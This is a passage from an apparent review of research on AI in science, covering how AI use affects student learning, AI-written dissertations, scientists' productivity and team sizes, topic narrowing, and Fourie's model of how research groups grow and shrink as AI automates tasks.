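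How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who handed over the coding averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Those who asked about concepts, or had the assistant write code and then questioned it until they understood the code, averaged 65% or more. But each group had only a handful of people, who chose their own way of working, so the more curious programmers may have both asked better questions and learned more. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no commercial reason to hope for this result.

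AI can also teach better than a good class. Greg Kestin and colleagues, in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), tested 194 Harvard students taking introductory physics. Half studied a topic at home with an AI tutor while the other half covered it in a class built around solving problems in groups, and they swapped for the next topic. Tests before and after each lesson showed a median gain more than twice as large with the tutor. The median student spent 49 minutes with it, compared with an hour in class. The instructors had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor and designed it to take students through one step at a time.

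Both of the tools that worked well relied on a teacher who already knew the answer and had decided how much to reveal. No teacher knows the answer to an open problem, but AI can now solve many beginner problems, so a system could solve one first, withhold the solution and give hints, much like a supervisor who can see how a problem will go. A trial comparing this with ordinary use of AI and with working alone would be closer to a doctoral student's situation than any of these three experiments, which all tested people straight after a lesson on known material. None measured whether people could later ask a good question or recognise that an approach was hopeless.

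Koberda's distinction between productive and premature cognitive offloading fits these results. Offloading is productive when it removes drudgery without reducing a person's competence, and premature when the person would have become competent by doing the task. Having a computer check 500 cases is probably productive for a student who could check any one of them by hand. Asking AI for the main idea in a first research problem is premature. An established mathematician can safely hand over more than a student can, so a supervisor's own experience of AI is a poor guide to how it affects her students.

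Surveys of graduate students describe how they use AI but do not test what they learn. *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (2026) surveyed 83 people writing theses for professional degrees, 79 of whom had used AI. Of those 79, 89% had used it to understand and organise earlier literature, 73% had turned to it when stuck, and 62% had used it to develop their research questions or claims. While 73% called it an editor that helps organise thinking, only 34% called it a tool that writes for them. Students learn much of what a beginner problem can teach while they are stuck, so it matters a lot whether AI gave them a hint or a solution, and the survey doesn't show which.

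*AI and the PhD student* describes a survey by the journal *Nature* of almost 3,800 doctoral students. Three-quarters thought that AI tools could help students work more efficiently, and 65% worried that AI weakens thinking, research and writing skills. The Turkish pupils misjudged their own learning, so neither opinion is good evidence of how AI affects those skills.

### AI writing in 226,000 dissertations

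Writing is the only part of doctoral work in which researchers have measured AI use on a large scale. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) studied the dissertations of about 226,000 people who earned STEM doctorates at American universities between 2019 and May 2026. This covers nearly all graduates in the life, physical and mathematical sciences and about 85% of those in engineering. They ran every abstract through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, and checked a random sample of complete dissertations to confirm that an AI-written abstract is a good sign of AI writing in the rest. They then traced the graduates' jobs through LinkedIn profiles.

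*使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* ("Doctoral students who write dissertations with AI are less likely to stay in academia"; ScienceNet, 2026), citing *Nature*, reports that the AI-text detector Pangram flagged 1.7% of abstracts in 2023, 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in the first five months of 2026. The share was highest in mathematics and computer science, at 36%. Pangram flagged almost no abstracts from before 2023, when few students could have used such tools, which suggests that it rarely flags human writing. Gross told *Nature* that Pangram judged 90% of the flagged abstracts to be entirely AI-generated. Ison's *Increase in AI-generated text in higher education dissertations from 2020 to 2025* put AI use in science and engineering dissertations at 18.3% for 2024–2025, close to the 18.8% that Gross and colleagues found for 2025.

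AI writing is less common in philosophy. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the same team, at Weinberg's request, analysed American philosophy dissertations and found AI writing in 1.3% of abstracts in 2024, 7.8% in 2025 and 11.1% of those examined so far for 2026. Weinberg cautions that such figures don't show how students used AI. Within science and engineering, students from non-English-speaking countries and students at lower-ranked programmes used it more, and some may mainly have wanted better English. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any AI use.

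Gross and colleagues then compared the careers of graduates of the same programme and cohort. Among those with a first degree from the United States, graduates with AI-written abstracts were 17% less likely than the others to go into academia and 16% more likely to go into industry. The link was weaker among graduates with a first degree from another country.

The data don't show that AI use made these people worse researchers, as Gross and colleagues acknowledge. Another explanation, Gross suggests, is that students bound for industry may use AI more because they don't expect anyone to judge them on their dissertations.

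A small difference in habits would be enough to produce the whole gap. Suppose a programme has 200 graduates, of whom 100 want to go into academia and 100 into industry, and all of them do. Suppose also that 26 of the first group and 33 of the second let AI write their abstracts. Then 26 of the 59 AI users (44%) go into academia, compared with 74 of the 141 others (52%). The users are 16% less likely to enter academia and 18% more likely to enter industry, almost exactly as in the study, even though AI has not affected anyone's ability.

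It's also possible that students who find research hard both lean on AI more and win fewer academic posts, or that relying on AI has weakened some students' research skills. Job records can't distinguish between these explanations, and a researcher who moves to industry may be just as skilled as one who stays in academia.

The study also provides little evidence about beginner problems, because most of these graduates learned to do research before AI could do much of it. The dissertations mostly reflect AI help with the last stage of a doctorate. Students who have a system like ChatGPT 5.5 Pro when they begin their first research problem will not appear in figures like these for several years.

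Researchers disagree about how much students lose by handing over their writing to AI. Gross and colleagues think they lose a good deal, because writing forces researchers to state their ideas precisely and often reveals failures of logic and method. Fourie, in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, argues that the two are different. He wants to protect the practice that builds judgement while removing the language barriers that keep good evidence from being seen. The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* gives both sides, including the argument that people who explain their reasoning to an AI system are still making it explicit. In mathematics, the loss probably depends on which writing the student hands over. Students often discover that a step fails while writing out a proof, but the results are usually settled by the time they write the abstract.

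### Can students move on to harder problems?

Koberda accepts that calculators and other computational tools safely made some manual skills obsolete, and Tao expects something similar from AI. In an interview described in Hvylya's *Human-AI hybrids will dominate math far longer than people think, Tao says*, he acknowledged that within a decade AI could handle much of what mathematics students now spend their time on, and predicted that researchers would move on to harder problems. He imagined AI mapping a new field by making all the easy observations, then marking the difficult parts for human experts.

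AI still leaves many problems unsolved. OpenAI's October manuscripts formed 372 groups of related results, so if each group answers one question, the model solved about one in eleven of the 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. But the remaining problems are usually the wrong ones for a beginner. A system that can produce a thesis chapter in an afternoon failed to solve them, so on average they will be harder than the ones supervisors used to choose. If AI makes the easy observations, which are the beginner problems in Tao's picture of a new field, students would have to start with the parts he leaves to experts.

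The comparison with calculators also has limits. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, but a student who gives AI the whole problem hands over that decision. People can trust a calculator without being quick at long division because it is hardly ever wrong. An AI argument can contain a subtle mistake that takes years of training to find, as Koberda points out. Lean can catch the mistake in a formal proof, but students still need training to see why a theorem holds or whether it was worth proving.

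Students may not need open problems to learn, though. Anyone who doesn't look up the answer to Nathanson's question can still learn the same lesson from it, just as students learn from textbook exercises with solutions at the back. But they lose the thrill of answering an open question and the publication that came with it. Gowers finds it satisfying to solve a problem whose answer is known, but he doesn't think this is reason enough to spend several years on research. Students who choose to work without AI will also be competing with students who use it. Gross and colleagues expect competition for places in journals and conferences to push doctoral students towards AI, because academic careers depend on output.

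Koberda says it is not yet clear whether AI offers a shortcut to the judgement that students used to build through years of such work. He wants students to train partly without AI and partly using it freely, and he expects mathematicians to need many years of evidence to get the balance right.

Gowers still recommends struggling with hard problems because, he argues, solving them gives people an insight into how problem-solving works that they don't get from reading other people's solutions. He expects people with this insight to be significantly better at solving problems with AI, just as good programmers get more out of AI coding tools than weaker ones do. If he is right, a few years of working without AI would be worthwhile even for someone who plans to use it for the rest of her career.

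## What happens to scientists who adopt AI, and to the fields they work in?

Scientists who adopt AI publish more papers and collect more citations than those who don't, so a young researcher who avoids it is probably taking a career risk. It is less certain how much of the advantage comes from AI, because productive people are also more likely to adopt it. In the largest study of the question, papers that use AI have fewer junior authors and cluster on fewer topics. Some smaller studies find that AI projects have larger teams. Very little of the evidence is about mathematics.

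### Forty-five years of papers in six sciences

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. To find the papers that used AI, the team trained a language model on papers from AI journals and conferences, with a random selection of other papers as counterexamples, and applied it to every title and abstract. Experts then labeled 1,320 papers without seeing the model's results. The model scored 0.875 against the experts' labels, on a scale where 1 would mean that it had flagged every AI paper and nothing else. It classed 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

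Researchers who had adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who had not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Hao and colleagues treated a paper's last author as the project's leader, as is conventional in these sciences. They counted scientists as "junior" until they first appeared as last author and "established" from then on, so a postdoc with ten first-author papers could still be junior. Across 2.3 million careers, juniors who adopted AI took an average of 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 years for other juniors. About 45% of junior adopters went on to lead a project, a rate 13.64% higher than for other juniors, though the difference was statistically significant in only four of the six disciplines, even by a lenient test.

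AI papers also had smaller teams. They averaged 5.57 authors (1.99 junior and 3.58 established), compared with 6.90 (2.89 junior and 4.01 established) on other papers. Having fewer junior authors accounts for about two-thirds of the difference. This compares two sets of papers, and research teams in general were growing throughout the period, so it doesn't show that any group let people go after adopting AI.

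### How adopters can gain while junior places shrink

AI adopters may become project leaders sooner partly because their teams include fewer juniors. Each paper has one last author, who is counted as its leader. On a paper with 5.57 authors, 18% of them are last, and on a paper with 6.90, 14% are. If a group leaves one junior off each project, the remaining members become last authors sooner, even if their jobs and abilities haven't changed. A junior who was never taken on does not lower the average for adopters. If she never published, she is not in the data, and Hao and colleagues also excluded from their career analysis anyone whose publications all fell within a single year.

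A field that publishes P papers a year, with j junior researchers on each paper and each junior on a papers a year, employs P × j ÷ a juniors. With 100 papers a year, 2.89 juniors per paper and one paper per junior, it employs 289. If every group moved to the AI adopters' figure of 1.99 juniors per paper, the field would employ 199, and it would have to publish 145 papers to employ 289 again. Adopters also appear on more papers each, which raises the output needed to keep the same number of juniors employed. If that increase were 10%, the field would need to publish about 160 papers.

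Where universities fill permanent posts only when people leave, a researcher who gets one sooner by adopting AI gets it ahead of someone else. Adopting AI could therefore help her career even though her whole generation would gain no posts by doing the same.

### How much of the gain comes from AI?

A scientist counts as an adopter after a single AI paper, and people who write many papers have more chances to write one. If half of all scientists wrote 2 papers in a career and half wrote 20, and 0.75% of papers involved AI at random, about 1.5% of the first group and 14% of the second would have at least one AI paper. The adopters would average 18 papers each and the others about 10, a ratio of nearly 1.8, even though AI had made nobody more productive. Part of the threefold gap in output between adopters and other scientists must come from this effect.

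Hao and colleagues tried to deal with the problem by comparing 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar records up to then but never used it. By the tenth year, the adopters were receiving 24% more citations and publishing 10% more papers a year. These gains are worth having, but they are a small fraction of the headline figures. The estimates may still be too high, because the comparison group includes only people who never went on to write an AI paper, which tends to select people who wrote less.

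The head start of 1.37 years may partly reflect when adopters began publishing. AI papers were rare in 1980 and are much more common now, so adopters tend to have started recently. Anyone in the data who began publishing in 2015 and went on to lead a project must have done so within about ten years, and Hao and colleagues left out slower scientists who were still publishing as juniors. Recent starters therefore look quick whether or not they use AI. The researchers do not claim to have established cause and effect.

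Most of the AI in these papers is also old. The most common methods were support vector machines and principal component analysis, which sort and simplify data, followed by neural networks that recognise images. A biologist who trained software to count cells in 2012 is classed as an adopter, but one who used ChatGPT to write her code and paper in 2024 probably isn't, unless she said so in the abstract. Hao and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 4.8 million papers published since 2023. The results for citations and topics were in the same direction, but too little time had passed to repeat the career analysis.

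They excluded mathematics and computer science because researchers in those fields both develop AI methods and apply them. Their way of identifying leaders would not have worked in mathematics anyway, because mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically.

The benefits also depended on who the adopter was. Men who adopted AI were less likely to leave academia than men who didn't, and the same was true of researchers in North America and the Asia-Pacific region. The difference was smaller for women and much smaller for Black researchers and for those in Africa and South America. Tan, Chen and Bu (2026), in *Translating AI into scientific impact*, found that among authors outside computer science, senior scholars gained more citations than juniors from citing any AI research, while juniors gained more from relying on it heavily. They suggest that established scholars get credit just for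 keeping up with AI, whereas newcomers have to show that they can use it.

### Output in the age of ChatGPT

The best evidence on how language models affect scientists' output comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI writing, they compared word frequencies in abstracts from before 2023 with those in versions of the same abstracts rewritten by an OpenAI model. They counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that looked more like the rewritten versions. They then compared how many preprints adopters and similar non-adopters posted before and after that date.

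After scientists adopted AI, their output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, the main server for mathematics, physics and computer science, by 52.9% on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and by 59.8% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences. These figures exclude preprints on AI itself and do not separate out mathematics. The gain was largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, between 43.0% and 89.3% depending on the server. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it was between 23.7% and 46.2%. This pattern suggests that much of the gain came from AI making it easier to write in English. That would be good news for researchers who had been held back by their English rather than their science.

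These figures are more relevant to today's students than those of Hao and colleagues, but both sets have the same flaw. The detector can identify an adopter only when she posts something, so an author entering a busy period is more likely to be identified as an adopter at the start of it. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that AI caused the rise. But the figures could also be too low for today, because the models of early 2024 were much weaker than current ones.

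Publishing more papers does not necessarily produce more knowledge. Among preprints written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference, but among AI-assisted preprints, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues expect that if good prose stops being a sign of careful work, editors may rely on authors' reputations and institutions instead. That would hurt newcomers most, including those whom AI had helped to write good English.

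The findings on grant applications are similarly mixed. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes a study of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from the two main American science funders, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. Proposals written with more AI help had less original ideas that often resembled earlier projects. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding*, they also led to about 5% more publications, though rarely to highly cited ones. This pattern did not appear in projects funded by the National Science Foundation.

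### Do researchers who use AI work in smaller teams?

Other studies disagree with Hao and colleagues about team size, or find a much smaller difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, estimated how much of the text AI had modified in 144,930 papers from the PLoS and Nature families of journals, then paired papers published after ChatGPT's release that showed strong signs of AI writing with similar papers that did not. The AI-assisted papers averaged 6.13 authors and the others 6.39, a gap of about 4%, compared with 19% in Hao and colleagues. In the Nature journals alone, the gap could have been due to chance.

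Authors on their AI-assisted teams were also earlier in their careers, having published for an average of 17.6 years, compared with 18.5 in the other group. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that teams using AI include fewer junior researchers, because the two studies measured different things. Hao and colleagues looked at papers that used AI as a research method and counted the authors who had never led a project. Zhang and colleagues looked at papers that somebody had probably used AI to write and averaged the authors' career lengths. Younger researchers may use AI for writing more often, which could explain the younger teams.

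*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) examines how research teams divide their work. It covers 117,211 papers published from 2018 to 2025 in *PLOS ONE*, which requires authors to state who did what using 14 standard roles, such as data curation and writing the original draft. After ChatGPT's release, fewer people shared each task than the earlier trend implied, especially in developing the idea, carrying out the study and writing it up. Each person also took on a narrower range of tasks. Bianchini and Coroama argue that a language model gives each researcher some of their teammates' expertise, so a second person adds less to a task. They accept that language models may also make coordination easier, but their explanation holds as long as this benefit does not fully offset the second person's smaller contribution.

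The change was concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together before. Teams of long-standing collaborators changed little, as one would expect if habits slow reorganisation. But Bianchini and Coroama did not observe who used AI. They compared papers from one journal before and after a cutoff date, so anything else that changed how new teams formed after 2022 could have contributed.

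If the pattern is real, it matters for training even where no job disappears. A doctoral student who helps to plan a study, runs part of it and drafts a section sees more experienced people do all three. If each task has one owner, she may do only the analysis. Hao and colleagues checked their definition of a junior scientist against authors' statements about who did what, and found that scientists start with mostly technical work and take on more conceptual work as they approach leadership. Narrower roles could interrupt that progression, but no one has yet tested this.

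Two studies suggest that scientists who use AI work in larger teams. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, analysed successful and unsuccessful proposals to a large international funding agency. Projects that used AI had larger teams, spent more of their budgets on people and took on a wider range of tasks, but their scientific results improved only modestly. *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (2023) compared an AI paper with a non-AI paper by the same scientist in the year she first used AI. The AI paper had an extra co-author, typically a computer scientist, and people who had never published before appeared somewhat more often on AI papers. This comparison removes most of the differences between adopters and non-adopters, so the result is a serious challenge to the idea that AI research has less room for newcomers.

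| Study | How it identified AI | Team size with AI | Less experienced members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Titles and abstracts, 1980–2025 | 5.57 authors against 6.90 | 1.99 juniors against 2.89 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wording of the full text, after ChatGPT | 6.13 authors against 6.39 | Authors about ten months younger in career terms |
| Bianchini and Coroama | Papers before and after ChatGPT | Slightly smaller | Fewer people on each task |
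| Hosseinioun and colleagues | Grant proposals | Larger | More money spent on people |
| *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* | A scientist's first AI paper | One extra author | Newcomers somewhat more common |

Several of these results can be true together. One grant may fund many papers, so a large project team can produce papers with short author lists. A scientist using AI for the first time may also need a specialist, but she can do without one later, or can now use a language model instead. The two studies that found larger teams mostly describe AI that a group has to build or learn, while those that found smaller teams after 2022 describe a product that anybody can open in a browser. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) forecasts that teams will grow and then shrink as AI improves, but found no detectable effect on team size through 2025.

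The evidence is therefore stronger for a small recent fall in authors per paper than for a large loss of junior positions. Author lists are also an imperfect measure of jobs, because they omit uncredited technicians and students, and because a group can keep its staff while running more projects with fewer people on each.

### Do fields become narrower?

Hao and colleagues found that papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics than papers that didn't. They used a second language model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. From each discipline they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others, and measured the distance from the centre of each group to its farthest paper. They did this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. Each distance depends on a single outlying paper, so the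 measure is fragile, but AI papers were also less evenly spread on a measure that does not depend on outliers. AI papers covered a narrower range in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

Papers that cite the same AI research also cite one another less often. Hao and colleagues measured this as engagement, the share of possible citations among those papers that actually occur. If ten later papers cite an original paper, there are 45 possible citations among the ten, and nine actual citations would make engagement 20%. Engagement was 22% lower for papers citing AI research, which in this example would mean about seven citations instead of nine. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many researchers build on one popular paper without noticing that some of them are doing nearly the same thing.

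The most likely cause is the availability of data. AI spread furthest in topics whose papers often mention data, and this correlation rose from 0.24 in the early period to 0.43 since 2023, as models grew larger. A topic's previous funding and citations made almost no difference. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are inherently scarce, may therefore receive less attention. In mathematics, statements that a computer can check might play the same role as abundant data, in which case AI would draw people towards questions that are easy to formalise.

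Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, reached a similar conclusion from 227 million works in all fields. AI research was concentrated in a few topics closely tied to computer science. It attracted more citations than other research, but journals retracted it more often, except in some of the physical sciences and engineering. This is another reason not to treat adopters' citation gains as a measure of better science.

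Both studies compare AI papers with other papers, so neither shows that whole fields have narrowed. When fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, the rest of the field can still explore other topics. The concern is that fields may narrow as that share rises.

Other evidence suggests that AI may broaden what scientists read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who had adopted language models cited more books, and cited work that was slightly newer and less famous. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, Bing users opened books on arXiv 26.3% more often, relative to people who came from Google. Reading more widely may help scientists ask more varied questions, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

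Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, measured the creativity of more than a million papers by scoring novelty and citations together. AI papers were between 5.5 and 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining knowledge in unusual ways. Papers that adapted AI to a particular scientific problem did relatively better at introducing new concepts, which the researchers detected from new phrases. These findings can be reconciled with the narrowing, because a paper that applies image recognition to fossils may score as highly novel for combining two distant literatures, but a thousand papers that each apply image recognition to something will resemble one another.

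### What teams lose with fewer beginners

If AI does lead groups to take on fewer newcomers, it could also affect the kind of science they produce. Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, studied 29 million papers from 1941 to 2020 and found that teams with a larger share of first-time authors wrote more disruptive papers. A disruptive paper is one that later researchers cite without also citing the work it built on, as if it had replaced that work. The score is D = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C), where A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and C the number that cite only the references.

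The pattern held in all eight decades, all 19 disciplines, including mathematics, and at every team size. Beginners' teams also cited less popular work and combined sources in more unusual ways. Beginners did best alongside early-career colleagues or co-authors with disruptive records, and less well alongside senior colleagues. Kamal and Baten think beginners are less attached to a field's assumptions and more willing to take risks.

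The effect is small, with a correlation of 0.11 between the share of beginners and disruption, so the share of beginners explains only about 1% of the variation in disruption. Teams with many beginners also received fewer citations overall, though their most disruptive papers did well. Some of the beginners' advantage may come from the formula for D, because they cite less popular work. In the example above, if the paper had cited work that only 2 other papers cited, rather than 12, D would have doubled to 0.4 with no change in how anyone used the paper itself. Kamal and Baten do not claim that beginners cause disruption.

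If beginners do make papers more original, a group that replaces a first-time author with AI gives up a little originality on each paper, and a field in which every group does so may lose more than any one group notices. Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI were less disruptive than others, though they were cited more. But the juniors missing from AI teams in their study were people who had not yet led a project, and many had published before, so this finding can't simply be added to the one about first-time authors. AI may also supply the unusual combinations of ideas that beginners used to bring, as the results of Ding and colleagues suggest it sometimes can.

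## Will research groups need fewer people?

AI takes over tasks, so each project needs fewer people, but it also makes research cheaper, so a group can do more of it. Whether groups grow or shrink depends mainly on their funding. A group with a fixed budget would employ fewer people with each task it handed to AI.

Johan Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University, models the two effects together in *AI and the Research Team*. Fourie forecasts that groups in the most easily automated fields will grow until about 2027 or 2028 and then shrink.

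### How a group could grow and then shrink

In Fourie's model, a group has one leader and any number of members. The leader supplies judgement and has limited attention. The members supply execution, which means running experiments, writing code, collecting data and working out proofs. AI can take over execution but never replaces the leader.

The weight of execution in the group's output is b, so doubling execution multiplies output by 2^b. With b = 0.6 that is only about 1.5, because the same leader has to spread her attention over twice as much work. Giving a task to AI costs r times as much as giving it to a person, and AI does a share s of the tasks. If a unit of execution costs 1 when people do all of it, it costs 1 − (1 − r)s with AI. With r = 0.1 and AI doing half the tasks, the cost is 0.55.

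The leader buys more execution until another unit would cost more than the output it adds. With b = 0.6, she would buy 5.7 times as much if the cost halved. People do only the remaining share of the tasks, 1 − s, so the number of members, as a multiple of the starting number, is

(1 − s) ÷ [1 − (1 − r)s]^(1/(1 − b))

Suppose AI does half the tasks and then takes over one more in every hundred. Each unit of execution now needs 2% less of the members' work, but the group buys 4% more units, so it hires. If AI already does 95% of the tasks, the same step removes 20% of the members' remaining work and the group buys only 17% more units, so it shrinks. Groups stop growing when the automated share reaches

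s* = (b − r) / (b(1 − r))

If r is greater than b, AI is too expensive for the group to grow at all. Fourie's benchmark values, b = 0.6 and r = 0.1, give s* = 0.5/0.54, or about 93%. The table follows a group with those values, and all its figures are multiples of the starting level. The budget covers execution but not the leader's own pay. The two budget columns are this reference's calculation, not Fourie's.

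| Share of tasks AI does | Members, if the group buys all the execution worth buying | Budget this would take | Members on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.91 |
| 92.6% | 6.5 | 14.7 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 27.8 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 31.6 | 0 |

A group that started with ten members would grow to 22 and then 65, fall back to 25, and end as a leader working alone with AI.

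### The same group on a fixed budget

To employ those 65 people, the group would need almost 15 times its original budget. If the budget stayed the same, the group would shrink from ten members to nine, then to four or five, then to one. But when AI did 92.6% of the tasks, the same budget would buy six times as much execution, and output would nearly triple.

On a fixed budget, money spent on AI can't go to salaries, so the group shrinks at every step unless AI is free. To keep all ten members, it would need 10% more money when AI did half the tasks, 2.25 times its original budget at 92.6% and 11 times at 99%. If AI cost a fiftieth as much as a person instead of a tenth, the group could keep eight of its ten members at 92.6% without more money.

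The group grows in Fourie's version because he assumes its leader is like a firm that can sell everything it produces at the same price. When research gets cheaper, she does far more of it and earns enough to cover the cost. With AI at a fiftieth of a person's cost, the group would grow 67-fold before it began to shrink, on a budget 164 times the original, more than any university group could raise.

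A principal investigator with a three-year grant has a fixed sum to spend, and governments don't automatically raise science budgets when research becomes cheaper. One group can win more grants by doing more with AI, but if every group tries this, total funding still depends on the funders. Hosseinioun and colleagues found larger teams in AI grant proposals, which fits the growth in Fourie's model, but proposals for bigger projects don't increase a funding agency's budget.

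Another model, which fixes the amount of work instead of the budget, gives a similar result. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) calculates the team size that would finish a project soonest when each extra person shares the work but adds to the time spent coordinating. The best team has 100 people without AI, 60 with agents that double the speed of the work and 18 with agents that make it ten times faster. Better agents always shrink the team because the project stays the same size. By the same formula, the best team with the fastest agents would have 100 people again only if the project were 30 times larger.

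AI companies are probably closer to the turning point than any university group. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 AI workdays for every human workday. If an agent's workday were as productive as a person's, AI would be doing about 85% of the work there, still short of 93%. But some of the agents' work may be wasted, and writing code is only one of a researcher's tasks. These companies can also raise money because of their AI, so their staff numbers would be a poor guide to those of university departments.

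### Tasks that need a person

Some research tasks, which Fourie calls irreducibly human, need a person however good software becomes. If they make up a share h of the work, AI can do at most 1 − h of it. A group begins to shrink only if h is smaller than 1 − s*, about 7.4% at his benchmark values. If h is larger, the group grows to a limit and stays there. For example, if a fifth of the tasks need a person, the limit is 4.8 times the group's starting size.

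If a research group's budget is fixed, the share of its tasks that only people can do limits how many members it could lose. A group would lose at most 9% of its members if half its tasks need a person, and at most 29% if a fifth do. A laboratory that needs people to handle its animals or instruments therefore has some protection even if its funding never grows, while a group of mathematicians may have none.

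Physical work is the clearest example of an irreducibly human task, but there may be others. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat human judgement as indispensable for weighing trade-offs, understanding context and inferring the best explanation of a surprising result, especially where data are scarce. They assume this, so it isn't evidence that AI will never do these things. The irreducibly human share of the work may also shrink as robots improve, whereas Fourie treats it as fixed.

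To estimate the share in different fields, Fourie scored the abstracts of 120 articles from each of 30 fields, published in 2015 or 2019. An article scored 0 if the work was theory, simulation, software or the analysis of existing data, 1 if it involved laboratory work, fieldwork, clinical work or fabrication, and one-half if it combined the two. Algebra and number theory scored 0, as did theoretical computer science. The next five lowest were computer science applications, topology and geometry, probability and statistics, political science, and statistical physics. These seven fields fall below the 7.4% threshold, so he expects their groups to shrink first. Economics, in eighth place, is a tenth of a percentage point above the threshold. Applied mathematics is eleventh, behind astronomy. Cell biology, biochemistry, organic chemistry and zoology are near the top of the scale.

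The order seems sensible, but the scores measure only physical work. An algebraist scores 0 because she handles no samples, but AI may still be unable to do some of what her students and co-authors do. In the model, an algebra group never reaches a peak if more than 7.4% of its members' work is something AI can't do, such as choosing good questions or explaining a result. The forecast for mathematics therefore depends heavily on this share, which nobody has measured.

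### No effect on team size through 2025

If the model is right, teams should at first grow faster where there is less physical work. Fourie tested this in several ways and found no support for it. After 2022, the number of authors per paper rose faster in the more physical fields, the opposite of the prediction. But those fields had already been moving towards larger teams for two decades, and the difference disappeared once he accounted for that trend. Within fields, computational papers gained about 4% more authors than physical ones, which could easily have been chance.

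In his most careful test, he followed 2,279 group leaders across 36,186 preprints. He scored how physical each leader's research had been before 2020, then checked whether the number of authors per paper changed differently as AI improved for leaders in the same field whose research was more or less physical. It didn't, and neither did the number of papers each leader produced per year. Provisional data to June 2026 showed the same result.

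The test was not precise enough to rule out a substantial effect. Taken at face value, Fourie's margin of error means that going from no automation to full automation could leave the most physical groups with anywhere from 27% fewer authors to twice as many, relative to the least physical groups. The method also could not detect a change that affected every group in a field equally, such as a general drop in authors per paper.

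Fourie thinks he looked too early. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, only 20% regularly used coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own, and most of the growth had come since late December 2025. Researchers form teams well before they post papers, so he expects the first response in the second half of 2026 at the earliest. This is reasonable if agents are what changes team size, but chatbots spread sooner. Bianchini and Coroama cite a global survey of more than 2,400 researchers in which 84% were using AI tools, and 80% relied on general-purpose chatbots. If chatbots were enough to change how many people a group needs, Fourie's data should show at least the start of a response.

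### Research assistants in economics

Author lists leave out most of the junior people who clean data and write code for economists. Economists usually thank their research assistants by name in their working papers, so the assistants can be counted. In *AI and the research assistant* (2026), Fourie counted them in papers from 24 series up to October 2026, and compared papers by the same economist with and without a disclosure of AI use. Economists thanked an average of 0.83 assistants per paper without a disclosure, and 0.55 more per paper with one.

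Papers whose authors used AI for coding, data or analysis thanked 0.68 more assistants, while those whose authors used it only for writing thanked no more than usual. Papers that disclosed AI use were also about five pages longer, mostly because of longer appendices. This would be expected if AI made analysis easier and economists responded by doing more of it and bringing in people to help.

If AI cuts the time assistants spend on an analysis from ten hours to four, an economist has to run two and a half times as many analyses to give her assistants the same amount of work. Fourie's acknowledgement data don't measure hours or jobs. An assistant who worked on one paper last year and helps on three this year will appear in three sets of acknowledgements, although the economist still employs one person. More ambitious projects may also need both AI and assistants, in which case AI didn't cause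 the extra acknowledgements. Most papers that disclose AI use come from a few series, so the result may not hold across economics.

In each half-year from 2022 to 2026, between 27% and 32% of economics papers from universities, central banks and research institutes listed an assistant in their acknowledgements, while the share disclosing AI use rose from zero to about one in six. So far, AI has not removed assistants from economics papers. It may have helped economists who never had one. Fourie cites work by Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang, who found that AI narrowed the productivity gap between economists with and without assistants. Some economists without assistants might otherwise have hired one later, and those missing jobs wouldn't show up in a count of acknowledgements.

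### When groups might start to shrink

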